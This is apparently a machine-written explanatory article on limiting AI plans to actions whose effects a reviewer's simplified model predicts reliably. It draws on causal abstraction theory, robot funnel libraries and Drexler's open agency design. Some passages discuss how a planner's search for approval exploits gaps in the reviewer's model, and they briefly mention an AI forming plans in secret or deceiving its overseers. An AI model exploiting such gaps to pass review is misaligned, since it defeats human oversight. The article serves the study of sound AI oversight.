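# Limiting AI plans to actions whose effects a reviewer can model reliably

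## When a simplified model can be trusted to judge a plan

Limiting an AI system to actions whose effects people understand lets them check its plans before anyone carries them out. An AI system that designs a factory or reorganises a computer network can produce plans faster, and in more detail, than people can test them in the world, so whoever approves a plan relies on a simplified description of the world, such as a simulation, a spreadsheet or a set of rules about which operations are harmless. This description leaves most things out, and for some plans the omissions determine the outcome. One remedy is to improve the description. The other is to keep it simple and let the AI system build plans only from a fixed set of actions for which someone has shown the description to be accurate. Robotics, aviation, databases and operating systems all have versions of this idea, some of which predate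 its use in AI safety.

The *planner* is the AI or human that proposes what to do, and nobody has to trust it. The *reviewer* is the person, program or weaker AI that accepts or rejects a plan before anything happens. The *executor* carries out only accepted plans. The planner builds plans from an *action vocabulary*, the complete set of actions available to it. Each action is a *primitive*, such as a manoeuvre, a query operator or a library function. The *reviewer's model* is the simplified description the reviewer uses to predict what a plan will do.

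In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Eric Drexler argues for separating the roles of proposing, judging and carrying out plans in advanced AI. He contrasts this with the usual picture of a single powerful agent that forms plans internally, possibly in secret, and then acts on them itself. In an "open agency", generative models answer a prompt with many different proposals, most of which are discarded. Separate critics compare the rest, and separate agents with bounded tasks, budgets and schedules carry out the chosen plan step by step. Because one component hands the plan to another, it must be in a form the next component can act on, and Drexler regards a poorly explained plan as a good candidate for rejection. He has in mind jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug, where human organisations already split planning from auditing. An arbitrarily capable model could fill any of the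 roles he describes. David Dalrymple (davidad) had sketched a related design in December 2022, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. His Safeguarded AI programme has since largely superseded it.

Splitting the roles does not guarantee that the reviewer judges well. One reader of Drexler's post objected that a system can be pushed in the wrong direction, for instance towards ever larger budgets, even if each of its parts is mostly aligned with human wishes. Another replied that a deceptive answer leaves a record in the logs, and that people will stop using a model once they catch it deceiving them. That is a fair point, but catching a bad plan before it is carried out requires a reviewer that can accurately predict that plan's effects.

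### Why a search for approval finds the errors

Suppose a reviewer's model predicts harm correctly for 9,990 of 10,000 plans and badly underestimates it for the other ten. A planner that proposes plans at random will propose one of those ten about once in a thousand tries. But a planner that searches all 10,000 for the lowest predicted harm will choose one of the ten every time if their predictions are low enough. The only plan the reviewer sees is then one the model is wrong about, even though the model is 99.9 per cent accurate across all plans.

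This can happen even if the planner isn't hostile. The search uses only the prediction, so it can't distinguish a good plan from one whose low prediction comes from a gap in the model. A more capable planner searches more plans and so finds rarer gaps. The reviewer's model therefore has to predict correctly, on the questions the reviewer asks, for every plan the vocabulary allows, not just on average. A model that does so is *valid* for that vocabulary.

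### Exact transformations

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) made this condition precise in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, which examines when a detailed model and a coarse model of the same system agree about the effects of interventions. A structural equation model consists of variables, an equation that gives each variable's value in terms of the others and random noise, and a probability distribution for the noise. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value, so do(X₁ = 0) means "set X₁ to 0, whatever would otherwise have determined it".

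Their definition is unusual because every model comes with an explicit list of interventions, which need not include everything the equations would permit. Their small example is a room with a window, no curtains and two light bulbs, where the light switch is out of reach. Someone in the room can take out either bulb or both, but switching a bulb on and darkening the window are not on the list.

Let X be the state of the detailed model, Y the state of the coarse one, and I the set of interventions allowed on the detailed model. A map τ (tau) turns each detailed state into a coarse state. A map ω (omega) turns each detailed intervention into a coarse intervention. The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if

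distribution of τ(X) under i = distribution of Y under ω(i), for every i in I.

The map ω must also send at least one detailed intervention to each intervention in the coarse model. It must preserve how interventions build on one another, which matters when a plan has more than one step. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe the equation as two ways to calculate the same outcome. One can perform the intervention in full detail and summarise the result, or translate the intervention first and predict the result in the coarse model. For a heated gas, a physicist can follow some 10²² particles and then compute temperature and pressure, or can work with temperature and pressure from the start, and both calculations must agree.

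Applied to plan review, I is the set of plans that the vocabulary allows, τ is what the reviewer looks at, and ω is how the reviewer reads a plan. The equation then means that the reviewer's predictions about Y are right for all of those plans. (Where chance plays no part, "distribution" simply means "value".)

The condition "for every i in I" makes exactness depend on which interventions are allowed. Rubenstein and colleagues note that the transformations in their own examples would stop being exact if the detailed model allowed a larger set of interventions. In an election example from Beckers and Halpern, a campaign can show 99 voters either, both or neither of two advertisements. The voters fall into three blocs of 33, and the members of each bloc respond alike. A coarse model that tracks each bloc's vote total and the winner is exact as long as running advertisements is the only possible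 action. If someone can also set voter 3's ballot, there is no obvious coarse intervention that corresponds to this. So a model can only be called valid for a specified list of actions.

### Total cholesterol: a worked example

Rubenstein and colleagues motivate their definition with an example from medicine. Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and put patients on diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that higher total cholesterol increased the risk of heart disease, and others found that it reduced the risk. The total combines low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which most researchers now consider harmful, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which they consider protective. Two diets could therefore raise the total equally but have opposite effects on the heart.

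In an invented example, let L be LDL, H be HDL and T = L + H be the total, and let the true risk be R = 2L − H. The reviewer sees only T. Suppose every permitted diet produces three parts LDL to one part HDL, so that L = 3k and H = k, where k depends on the diet. Then T = 4k and R = 6k − k = 5k, so R = 1.25T. The reviewer can therefore calculate the true risk of any permitted diet from the total alone.

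A patient starts at L = 3 and H = 1, and the planner proposes a new kind of diet that removes the HDL and does not change the LDL.

| Diet (invented figures) | L | H | T | Predicted risk, 1.25T | True risk, 2L − H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted, k = 1 (starting point) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Permitted, k = 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4 | 4 |
| New: HDL removed | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3.75 | 6 |
| New: HDL doubled | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6.25 | 4 |

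The reviewer expects the risk to fall from 5 to 3.75, but it rises to 6. Each unit of HDL that a diet removes lowers the predicted risk by 1.25 and raises the true risk by 1, so a planner that searches for the lowest prediction favors diets that remove HDL. The error, predicted risk minus true risk, is 0.75(3H − L), which is zero only when L = 3H, that is, only on the old vocabulary.

The same problem arises whenever a summary merges things that have different effects. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) gives the example of a food scientist who replaces the carbohydrate, fat and protein in a dish with its calories, computed as 4, 9 and 4 per gram. Twenty grams of fat and 45 grams of carbohydrate both come to 180 calories, so the calorie count is safe for predicting body weight only if the two affect weight equally. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*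 (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) calls this requirement the *abstract invariance condition*, which says that detailed interventions with the same coarse description must have the same effects. It also proposes "projected abstractions", a definition that still makes sense when the condition fails. This helps a scientist who has only coarse data, but it helps a reviewer less, because no single prediction can be right for two diets with different effects, and the planner chooses which of the two to submit.

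### Leaks, and what counts as performing an action

A *leak* is a real-world effect that the reviewer's model leaves out, caused by a permitted action or a combination of permitted actions. The diet without HDL is forbidden as long as it stays off the list, so its unmodeled effects are not a leak. They become one if the list has an entry loose enough to permit the diet, such as "any diet that lowers total cholesterol".

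Leaks can also occur when a model is correct on every question the reviewer asks. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that deleting a variable which influences nothing else leaves an exact transformation for the remaining variables. A coarse model can thus be exact about heart disease while omitting another harm from the same diet, provided that harm does not affect any variable in the model. The proof does not determine which variables matter, so someone still has to choose what to include. A *side channel*, a leak through something not meant to carry information, such as a program's running time, typically gets past a reviewer because the model omits it.

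It can also be hard to tell whether a leak has occurred at all. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with a dialogue. Sofia maintains that A causes B, and she predicts what Omar will observe if he sets B to 5. Omar acts and B becomes 5, but A changes too. Sofia answers that he must have intervened on A as well, so the trial does not count. She accepts a trial only when the data match her prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this rule, every causal model that fits the undisturbed data counts as valid and no experiment can refute it.

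One might hope to avoid the rule by writing down sensible requirements for matching actions to modelled interventions. They consider four:

- An action that produces the same distribution as a modelled intervention counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- The match does not depend on which other interventions the model contains.
- An action that creates new dependencies between variables counts as no intervention at all.

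Each sounds harmless, but together they imply Sofia's rule for every action that changes anything in the coarse description, so at least one has to change. One option is to count only actions that set a variable with no remaining influence from its usual causes. The paper shows how an experiment can refute the total-cholesterol model under that reading.

If a plan does damage and its defenders may reply that the executor "did not really perform" the approved primitive, nobody will ever find a leak. Each primitive therefore has to be defined by a procedure, such as the exact commands the executor sends, before anyone knows the outcome. The definition also has to cover the variation within a single name. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that "perform a cataract operation" covers different surgeons, hours and equipment. If the vocabulary contains an entry that broad, the reviewer's model must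 hold for all the variants, since the planner may be able to choose among them.

### What a small vocabulary fails to test

Beckers and Halpern object that the definition of an exact transformation is too permissive. If few interventions are allowed, or few background circumstances have nonzero probability, the equation places very few constraints on the coarse model. In their extreme case, two unrelated models each stay in one fixed state, and the only allowed intervention is to do nothing. Each model then counts as an exact transformation of the other, because mapping every state of one to the fixed state of the other satisfies the definition.

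Beckers and Halpern also give a less artificial example, adapted here to lamps. In one building, lamp 2 copies lamp 1, and the operator can set lamp 1. In another, the lamps are independent, but the operator can only set both together, to the same position. The buildings respond identically to these actions, although their wiring differs. Beckers and Halpern concede that "there is in fact no problem" if one looks only at the allowed interventions, but they object that two different systems should not count as simplified versions of each other.

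Beckers and Halpern respond with a series of increasingly strict definitions. A *uniform transformation* must satisfy the equation for every probability distribution over background circumstances, which rules out the two unrelated models. In a *τ-abstraction*, ω is determined by τ, which rules out the lamps. A *strong abstraction* must also cover every intervention that the coarse model can express, which is often too much to require. In their example, the detailed model records an object's velocity, height and mass, and the coarse one records only its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing the mass alone still leaves every pair of energies possible, so the translation maps it to no intervention, even though doubling the mass doubles both energies. They recover a useful coarse model by permitting only interventions that set all three quantities at once. Even under the stricter definitions,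 then, a simple model stays correct because the actions are restricted.

The objection is serious for a scientist who wants to know how a system works, but an exact transformation is enough for a reviewer who judges plans built from a fixed list of primitives. It may no longer be enough when the list grows. If the operator gains a new primitive, "switch on lamp 1 alone", using it lights two lamps in the first building and one in the second. No earlier test could have told the reviewer which building this was. Similarly, ten thousand trials of three-to-one diets would confirm R = 1.25T to high precision but reveal nothing about a diet that removes HDL. Validating a model for one set of primitives doesn't show whether it will still hold when someone adds another, and a long record of successful predictions may make the addition look safer than it is.

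Background circumstances deserve as much attention, because a change in them can cause the same failure even if nobody edits the list. Suppose a new group of patients responds to the approved diets with five parts LDL to one part HDL. At L = 5 and H = 1, the total is 6 and the reviewer predicts a risk of 7.5, but the true risk is 9, so the model is no longer valid for this vocabulary.

### Safe alone, unsafe together

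Checking each action separately does not show whether a combination of actions is safe. Suppose a power line can carry 100 megawatts (MW) and a plan connects two loads of 60 MW each. Either load alone leaves 40 MW to spare, so a reviewer who checks each connection separately will approve both, and the line will then carry 120 MW. Checking each connection against the limit works for one-step plans but can fail once a plan has two steps. The operator can forbid the pair, which reduces the range of allowed plans, or give the reviewer a model that keeps a running total and accepts a new load only if the total stays at or below 100 MW.

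This is why Rubenstein and colleagues require ω to preserve the order among interventions. One intervention is below another in this order if the second does everything the first does and possibly more, as removing both bulbs includes removing one. The order reflects that someone can physically do one thing and then add another. They give an example in which the equation holds for each intervention separately but ω does not preserve the order. In the detailed model, someone sets one variable to 0 and then also sets a second to 0. The coarse model represents the first step as "set Y₁ to 1" and the two steps together as "set Y₁ to 0". A reviewer using the coarse model would therefore see the second step as contradicting the first, although it only adds to it.

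Testing every combination is hopeless. Twenty primitives in plans of ten steps make about ten trillion sequences. The alternative is a proof that proceeds step by step, and Banihashemi (2017), in *Online and Hierarchical Agent Supervision*, a doctoral dissertation on controlling software agents, gives conditions for one. Her running example is a shipment on its way from a warehouse to a café. The coarse theory has two actions, "take route" and "deliver". In the detailed theory, taking a route means driving two particular roads in turn, some of which may be closed, and delivering means unloading and then getting a signature. The coarse theory is a *sound abstraction* of the detailed one when three things hold:

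- Everything the coarse theory assumes about the starting situation is true in detail.
- After any sequence of coarse actions, the coarse condition for attempting a further action is met exactly when there is some way of carrying that action out in detail.
- After any such sequence, the detailed effects of the next action match the coarse description of them.

The phrase "after any sequence" covers interactions between primitives, which testing each one separately would miss. The two power loads would fail this condition, because once the first is on, connecting the second no longer has the effect that the simple rule describes. Banihashemi shows that when the conditions do hold, one can work out the details of an approved coarse plan one action at a time, without ever having to revise an earlier choice.

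### One-sided bounds and bounded error

Many reviewers don't need exact validity and most can't get it, but two weaker kinds are common. With a *one-sided bound*, a model may wrongly predict that a plan will exceed the limit, but if it predicts that the plan stays within the limit, the plan does. With *bounded error*, a model's predictions may be too high or too low, but never by more than a stated amount.

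The cholesterol numbers can illustrate both. The reviewer's error was 0.75(3H − L), which is zero or positive whenever H is at least a third of L. If the vocabulary is limited to such diets, 1.25T is an upper bound on the true risk. But in the last row of the table, where L = 3 and H = 2, the reviewer predicts 6.25, so a reviewer with a limit of 6 rejects a diet whose true risk is only 4. Such losses are part of the method's *capability cost*, meaning the useful tasks, speed or quality lost because the planner must stay within the vocabulary.

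Sound abstraction is one-sided in the same way. Anything the coarse theory proves also holds in the detailed theory, but the detailed theory may settle questions that the coarse one leaves open. In Banihashemi's example, the coarse theory bars priority shipments from route B and does not specify whether shipment 123 is a priority. A reviewer who approves only what the coarse theory proves will send it by routes A and C, which is the right decision because the detailed theory lists the shipment as express. If it had been an ordinary parcel in good weather, the reviewer would still have refused route B, even though it would have been open. Which direction of error is cautious also depends on the question. Overestimating the load on a power line is cautious if the concern is overheating, but lenient if a generator needs a minimum load to stay stable.

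Bounded error suits systems that a simplified model can't predict exactly, such as robots that fly only precomputed manoeuvres. Rubenstein and colleagues suggest relaxing their own equation to allow such error, because a slightly inaccurate model with few variables may be more useful than an accurate one with many. If the permitted diets keep 3H − L between −0.4 and 0.4, the reviewer's prediction is never off by more than 0.3. A reviewer with a limit of 6 can then accept predictions up to 5.7 and be sure that the true result is within the limit. Subtracting the margin turns a bounded error into a one-sided bound, but the reviewer again rejects some good plans.

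The margin must cover the model's worst-case error, because a planner that searches for favourable predictions will tend towards plans where the error makes the outcome look better than it is. A margin based on the typical error therefore offers little protection. The margin must also cover the error that builds up over the whole plan, so bounding the error of a single primitive is not enough. Ten steps that each add an error of up to 0.3 can be off by 3 at the end, and if each step also increases the error carried over from earlier steps by half, the total can reach about 34.

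Each of these guarantees compares the reviewer's model with a more detailed one, so someone has to establish that the detailed one is accurate. Xia and Bareinboim note that the earlier definitions let one decide whether a coarse model is a correct abstraction once both models are given, and that in practice neither is. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, report that there is still no unified formalism and no consensus on which of several related notions fits which situation. Any guarantee rests on a *trusted base*, the parts that must be correct for it to hold, such as a checker, a library or a physical assumption. How much that base must include varies a good deal. Lorenz and Tull contrast cases where the detailed model stands for an inaccessible truth about the world, as with weather or brains, with neural networks, where researchers know the detailed model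 perfectly because it is itself a computation. Diets and aircraft are like the weather, so their reviewers have to rely on measurement and margins. A programming interface is closer to the neural network because people wrote the detailed model and can, with effort, prove things about it, though the proof covers only what the program's text determines and not the heat, delay and electrical noise of the machine that runs it.

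## Robot manoeuvres with precomputed guarantees

A small aeroplane flying between poles has a fraction of a second to choose its next manoeuvre, too little time to simulate all the ways the air might push it off course. In *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning*, Majumdar and Tedrake (2017) did most of the computation before take-off. They fixed a list of manoeuvres and computed a *funnel* for each one. A funnel is a tube of states that the robot will not leave during the manoeuvre, provided disturbances stay within stated bounds. A state is everything the model tracks about the robot, which for the aeroplane is twelve numbers describing its position, its orientation and the rates at which they change. In flight, the planner only has to find a manoeuvre whose funnel misses the obstacles.

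The manoeuvres are the actions a plan can use, and the funnels are the reviewer's model of their effects. The model predicts that the robot will stay inside the funnel, but not exactly where, so its error is bounded.

### What keeps the robot in the tube

Each manoeuvre has a nominal trajectory and a feedback controller. The nominal trajectory is the path the robot would follow if nothing disturbed it. The controller measures the robot's deviation from that path and steers the robot back towards it. A funnel assigns a set of deviations F(t) to every moment t of the manoeuvre. If the robot starts in the permitted set of starting states, its deviation must lie in F(t) at every moment t, under any permitted disturbances.

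Simulated flights can't establish this, since they cover only the disturbances somebody thought to simulate. Majumdar and Tedrake use a *Lyapunov function* instead, a function V that is never negative and measures how far the robot has strayed. The funnel at time t contains all deviations for which V is at most some limit ρ(t). To escape, the robot would have to cross the boundary, where V = ρ. They therefore require that

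whenever V = ρ, dV/dt < dρ/dt, for every permitted disturbance.

On the boundary, V grows more slowly than the limit does, so the robot stays inside.

An invented one-dimensional example illustrates the condition. Let x be a robot's sideways deviation in metres, and suppose that dx/dt = −2x + w, where −2x is the controller's correction and w is drift caused by wind, at most 0.2 metres per second in either direction. Take V = x² and a constant limit of 0.0144, which gives a tube extending 0.12 metres to each side. Then dV/dt = 2x(−2x + w) = −4x² + 2xw. At the edge of the tube, with the worst permitted wind, this is −0.0576 + 0.048 = −0.0096. Because the limit is constant, dV/dt only has to be negative there, so the tube is a valid funnel. If a gust raises the drift to 0.3 metres per second, dV/dt becomes +0.0144 and the guarantee no longer applies.

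### Checking every state at once

With one variable, this takes a line of algebra. With twelve, it takes an algorithm that can show a polynomial to be positive throughout a region. Deciding whether a polynomial ever goes negative is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. But a polynomial that equals a sum of squares can't be negative, and a computer can search for such a sum efficiently by *semidefinite programming*, a standard form of convex optimisation. In the example,

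−dV/dt = 2(x − w/2)² + 2x² − w²/2.

The first term is a square, so it is at least zero. At the edge of the tube, x² is 0.0144 and w² is never more than 0.04, so the other two terms total at least 0.0288 − 0.02 = 0.0088. The expression is therefore positive for every permitted wind, and V falls. *Sums-of-squares programming* automates this kind of argument. It adds polynomials, called multipliers, that restrict the claim to the funnel's boundary and to permitted disturbances.

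Some polynomials are never negative but aren't sums of squares, so the search can fail to certify a valid funnel, which is an error on the side of caution. The algorithm also narrows the funnel, because a wider one touches more obstacles. It can't solve for everything at once, so it holds V and ρ fixed while it finds the multipliers, then holds the multipliers fixed while it improves V and ρ, and repeats. When it also designs the controller, it adds a third step. No round makes the funnel worse, but the process can stop before it reaches the narrowest one.

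The guarantees for the tested funnels are only approximate, for two reasons. The method needs polynomial equations of motion, so Majumdar and Tedrake replaced the real equations with third-degree approximations around each trajectory. They also checked the boundary condition at only 10 or 15 instants per manoeuvre, which they acknowledge "does not provide an exact funnel certificate", although earlier numerical examples suggest that the lost accuracy can be quite small.

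### Joining manoeuvres

A plan usually needs several manoeuvres in a row. Two funnels can be used in sequence if the outlet of the first (the set of states in which the robot may end) lies entirely inside the inlet of the second (the set of states from which the second guarantee holds). Majumdar and Tedrake call such a pair *sequentially composable*. Suppose an aeroplane has three manoeuvres and only its bank angle matters when it switches between them.

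| Manoeuvre (invented figures) | Inlet: bank angle at the start | Outlet: bank angle at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A: gentle left turn | −10° to 10° | −6° to 6° |
| B: straight flight | −10° to 10° | −3° to 3° |
| C: tight right turn | −4° to 4° | −4° to 4° |

B can follow A, and C can follow B. C can't follow A directly, because A may leave the aeroplane banked at 5° and C's guarantee holds only if the bank is 4° or less at the start. The reviewer therefore rejects A–C and accepts A–B–C, in which B, the straight stretch, levels the wings. The accepted plan needs more room, and if a pole blocks the straight stretch, there may be no acceptable plan. Many flights of A would have ended within 4° and could have gone directly into C.

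Every other ordered pair in the table fits, including each manoeuvre followed by itself. Once the reviewer knows which pairs fit, it can judge a plan of any length by checking each neighbouring pair, because all that matters from the earlier steps is that the robot is now somewhere in the last outlet. A library of 40 manoeuvres has only 1,600 ordered pairs to check. Banihashemi's conditions for a sound abstraction rest on the same step-by-step reasoning.

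In the model, an aeroplane handles the same way wherever it is and whichever way it is heading. The planner can therefore move a precomputed funnel to the aeroplane's current position, so one manoeuvre doesn't have to end where the next was computed to begin. Only the remaining quantities, such as speeds and bank angle, have to be matched in advance between one manoeuvre and the next.

The computation left for flight time is mostly geometric. The planner goes through the manoeuvres that may follow the last one, in order of preference. It shifts each funnel so that the current state lies in the inlet, thickens it by the robot's radius, and tests whether it touches an obstacle. If no funnel is clear, the robot carries out a failsafe manoeuvre, such as stopping or hovering, which is a simple form of backup controller. The planner chooses again when the manoeuvre reaches a set time, when a new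 obstacle appears in the funnel, or when the measured state has left the funnel. The state should never leave the funnel, so if it does, some assumption behind the guarantee was false. Majumdar and Tedrake note that any search method could assemble the sequence of funnels.

### Simulations and flights

The first simulations used a ground vehicle that always moves forward, at a speed known only to lie between 9 and 11 metres per second. Its library held 20 manoeuvres, and each funnel took five to ten minutes to compute. Majumdar and Tedrake generated 100 random obstacle fields and compared the funnel planner with an ordinary trajectory-library planner, which picks the nominal path that stays furthest from the obstacles. The funnel planner had a clear advantage in how far the vehicle got before it crashed. For example, in one case two obstacles stood close together ahead of the vehicle, and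 the path around them had more clearance than the path between them. But the path around them was much more sensitive to disturbances and could have ended in a collision, while the funnel of the straight path fitted through the gap.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the funnels, because the two planners also used different feedback controllers. The funnel planner's runs also ended in collisions. A funnel guarantees the manoeuvre that the planner accepts, but there may not be an acceptable one, and this vehicle had no way to stop.

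The experiments used a 77-gram model aeroplane with a 44-centimetre wingspan, flying indoors at about 12 miles per hour. Cameras tracked it 120 times a second, and a computer on the ground did the planning. To build the model, the researchers hung the aeroplane from a fish scale to measure its thrust and fitted other quantities, such as drag, to recorded flights. Computing a funnel for one left-bending manoeuvre took about an hour. The aeroplane then flew the manoeuvre 30 times from different starting states in the funnel's inlet and stayed inside the funnel every time. This is good evidence that the funnel is reliable for that manoeuvre, although 30 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent (at the usual 95 per cent confidence).

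For the obstacle tests, the researchers extended the library to 40 manoeuvres and set up 15 courses of poles, one with a hoop 90 centimetres across. The planner received the obstacles' positions only after launch. About 35 per cent of the gaps between obstacles were narrower than the aeroplane's wingspan. The aeroplane got through 14 of the 15 courses, each flown once, and then flew one of them five more times without failure. In a few launches it touched the operator's hand or otherwise started badly, and the planner cut the motor and let it glide down. The researchers repeated those launches and did not count them as failures.

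The room was too short for replanning, so the aeroplane flew a single manoeuvre per course. The flights therefore tested the funnels and the choice among them, but not the joining of one funnel to the next, which was tested in simulation.

### How the aeroplane got out

In the one failure, the aeroplane clipped a pole near the end of a course on which the planner had chosen a manoeuvre more aggressive than the one validated in 30 flights. Majumdar and Tedrake attribute this to *saturation*, meaning that the controller commanded more than the control surfaces could deliver. This had hardly ever happened in the validated manoeuvre, so they had left the limits out of the calculation to save computing time, and computed the rest of the library the same way. The planner was permitted to use the manoeuvre that failed, and tests of the gentler one had not revealed the problem. Difficult courses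 also make such failures more likely, because they rule out the gentle manoeuvres and leave the planner with those the model predicts least reliably.

They had already described two ways to include the control limits. The first checks the boundary condition separately for each control at its minimum, at its maximum and in between, which gives up to 3ᵐ conditions for m controls, or 81 for this aeroplane's four. The second needs less computation because it accepts only funnels in which the controls never saturate. The number of conditions then grows only linearly with the number of controls, but the funnels are more conservative. They write that, in hindsight, a more careful treatment would have included saturation.

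Disturbances can also invalidate the guarantee. In the simulations, the funnels allowed for uncertain speed or for a crosswind. The validated aeroplane funnel allowed for no disturbance or modelling error, because its purpose was to test whether the nominal model was good enough. The model was good enough indoors, but the calculation did not cover outdoor gusts. Even a funnel with a disturbance bound is only reliable if the bound is chosen well, and wind has no obvious maximum. Majumdar and Tedrake suggest replacing the absolute guarantee with an upper limit on the probability of leaving the funnel, which requires a probability model of the disturbances.

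Sliding a funnel from place to place assumes that the air behaves the same everywhere, which is reasonable in open space but less so near a floor or wall, where the airflow around a wing changes. The researchers also measured a delay of about 55 milliseconds between measurement and response, during which an aeroplane at this speed travels about 30 centimetres. They compensated by simulating the model 55 milliseconds ahead and steering from the predicted state, so the guarantees also depend on the simulation being accurate.

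Perception is probably the biggest weakness in these guarantees outside the laboratory. The collision check assumes that every obstacle lies within the regions the sensors report. A motion-capture system supplied those regions in the experiments, but a camera on the aeroplane could miss a branch, and the check could then approve a funnel that passes through it. Better funnels would not fix this. Majumdar and Tedrake call it an important open problem and expect only probabilistic guarantees when sensors can miss obstacles.

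### Gaps that no manoeuvre fits

A fixed library also excludes some safe flights. The hoop left at most 23 centimetres on each side of the aeroplane. Even the best funnel in the library overlapped the obstacles substantially in its computed position, and the planner found a way through only because it could shift funnels sideways and up or down before testing them. More manoeuvres would help, but the planner has to search them all in flight. *PiP-X* (2022), a later method that replans with funnels as the surroundings change, has the same trade-off, with a sparser library giving coarser plans.

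For some environments, one can prove that a library has enough manoeuvres to always avoid a collision. Majumdar and Tedrake did this for a simulated quadrotor, a helicopter with four rotors, in a forest of upright obstacles, using 21 funnels that allowed for a small crosswind. The proof requires that no obstacle is too wide for the library's sharpest manoeuvres to get round, that none is so deep that it cuts into the middle of a funnel, and that any two are far enough apart either sideways or along the direction of flight. An obstacle could still be just out of reach of one manoeuvre and then too close when the next began, so the quadrotor flies straight until the obstacle is exactly one manoeuvre ahead, and only then chooses. In a forest that meets the requirements, the planner always finds a clear funnel and the simulated quadrotor never crashes.

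Other methods do without the library. Contraction theory, a part of control theory, studies controllers that draw neighbouring trajectories together. If the controller shrinks the distance between any two trajectories at a rate λ, and disturbances push them apart at a speed of at most w, the robot ends up no further than w/λ from the trajectory it is tracking. In the one-dimensional example λ is 2 and w is 0.2, so the bound is 0.1 metres, the same as the width above which a tube was valid. The planner may then choose any path that is feasible under the nominal model and put the same tube around it, which removes many of the gaps in a library. The hard part is finding a controller that draws trajectories together throughout the range of states the robot will visit. A single tube width also has to cover both gentle and aggressive paths. The planner has many more paths to choose from than with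 a library, but the choice is still limited because the proof does not cover paths that demand more than the motors can give.

Another option is to compute a new funnel for each situation. In 2017, Majumdar and Tedrake wrote that faster methods related to sums-of-squares programming might allow this in real time, though at the time only for systems with relatively few state variables.

### Which symbols a set of skills requires

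Funnels help a reviewer check whether a robot will hit something. To review a plan for fetching a bottle from a cupboard, the reviewer also needs to know whether each step will still be possible when the robot reaches it. Engineers usually decide by hand what the reviewer's model should track. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) proves that the robot's skills determine what the model should track.

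In their framework a skill is a controller with an *initiation set*, the states from which it can run, and a rule for when it stops. The *image* of a skill from a set of states X is the set of all states in which the robot might find itself after running the skill from somewhere in X. Suppose the robot starts somewhere in Z and the plan is skill 1, then skill 2. It can certainly carry out the plan if and only if

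- Z lies inside the initiation set of skill 1, and
- the image of skill 1 from Z lies inside the initiation set of skill 2.

Longer plans repeat the second condition. A *symbol* here is a name for a set of states, such as "the cupboard is open". A model that can name every initiation set and compute every image is therefore enough to test any plan built from the skills. Nothing less is enough, because the condition is "if and only if", so any correct test must be equivalent to these comparisons. A reviewer with this model can ignore millions of camera pixels and still tell whether the plan will run.

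The theorem doesn't guarantee a simple model. If a skill sends every starting state to its own unrelated end state, computing the image takes an infinite table. Konidaris and colleagues therefore look for skills with a *subgoal* property, meaning that the robot's starting state doesn't affect its end state in any way that matters later. One fixed set of end states can then replace the image. A skill like "walk through the door you are facing" lacks this property because the result depends on the door, but the designer can split it into one skill per door. If every skill has the property, the model reduces to a graph with one node per skill and an arrow from one skill to another whenever the end states of the first lie inside the initiation set of the second. This is the same test used to check that funnels fit together, and Konidaris and colleagues recommend "funnel-shaped" skills that bring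 the robot from many starting states to few end states. Skills that change only some things, such as moving one object among many, need a richer model that records what each skill leaves unchanged.

The weaker form of the subgoal property depends on the vocabulary, because it requires only that differences between end states never affect whether any listed skill can run. In one test environment, a simulated hand may stop slightly to the left or right of a button, and the model leaves out this difference because pressing works from either side. If a designer added a skill that works only from the left, predictions made with the old symbols could be wrong. Exact transformations also depend on a fixed list of interventions.

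The theorem also covers less than a safety reviewer would want. It concerns whether the robot can complete a plan, so a plan that breaks a vase along the way still counts as feasible if no skill needs the vase. The framework represents a goal as an extra skill that can run only in goal states, and a designer could add a test for harm in the same way. But that would test only the states between skills, whereas a funnel also covers the motion during a skill, which is when a robot arm would hit the vase.

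### What happened when robots learned the symbols

Konidaris and colleagues first applied the method to a simulated playroom with 33 continuous state variables and 20 skills, where the hardest task is to make a toy monkey cry out. They wrote out the initiation and end sets by hand, and a program turned these into 20 symbols. An ordinary planner found the 13-step solution in about 3 milliseconds, compared with about 3 seconds for a simple search that worked directly with the underlying sets.

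The exact method became unusable when a program learned each set from 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples. Moving the hand to a button leaves it within 0.05 units of the button, and pressing the button requires it to be within 0.05 units, so there is no margin between the two sets. The program put one of the boundaries at about 0.046. The first skill's end states then no longer fit inside the second skill's initiation set, and the model rejects a plan that works. A funnel designer avoids this by leaving a margin between outlet and inlet.

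They responded by replacing sets with probabilities. The model estimates the chance that each step can run, given that the earlier ones did, and multiplies the estimates. In a computer game with nine skills, a program learned the model from 4,000 skill executions, then took less than a fifth of a second to find a plan for fetching the treasure and returning. The shortest successful plan had 42 steps. To keep the model small, the program treated any step with an estimated chance above 95 per cent as certain. This did no harm in the game, but in a review it could hide a high risk of failure. If 42 steps each work just over 95 per cent of the time, the whole plan succeeds only about 12 per cent of the time, yet the simplified model would treat it as certain.

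The last experiment used a real robot with two arms, which had to move a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard. It could not open either container while holding the bottle. A bright light in the cupboard blinded its sensor, and the open cupboard door blocked the light switch. Nobody had programmed these dependencies into the skills. The robot learned its symbols from 167 skill executions, which the researchers chose by hand for even coverage. It then found plans for both directions in about 5 milliseconds. To bring the bottle to the cupboard, it opened the cooler, left the bottle there, switched off the light, opened the cupboard and then went back for the bottle.

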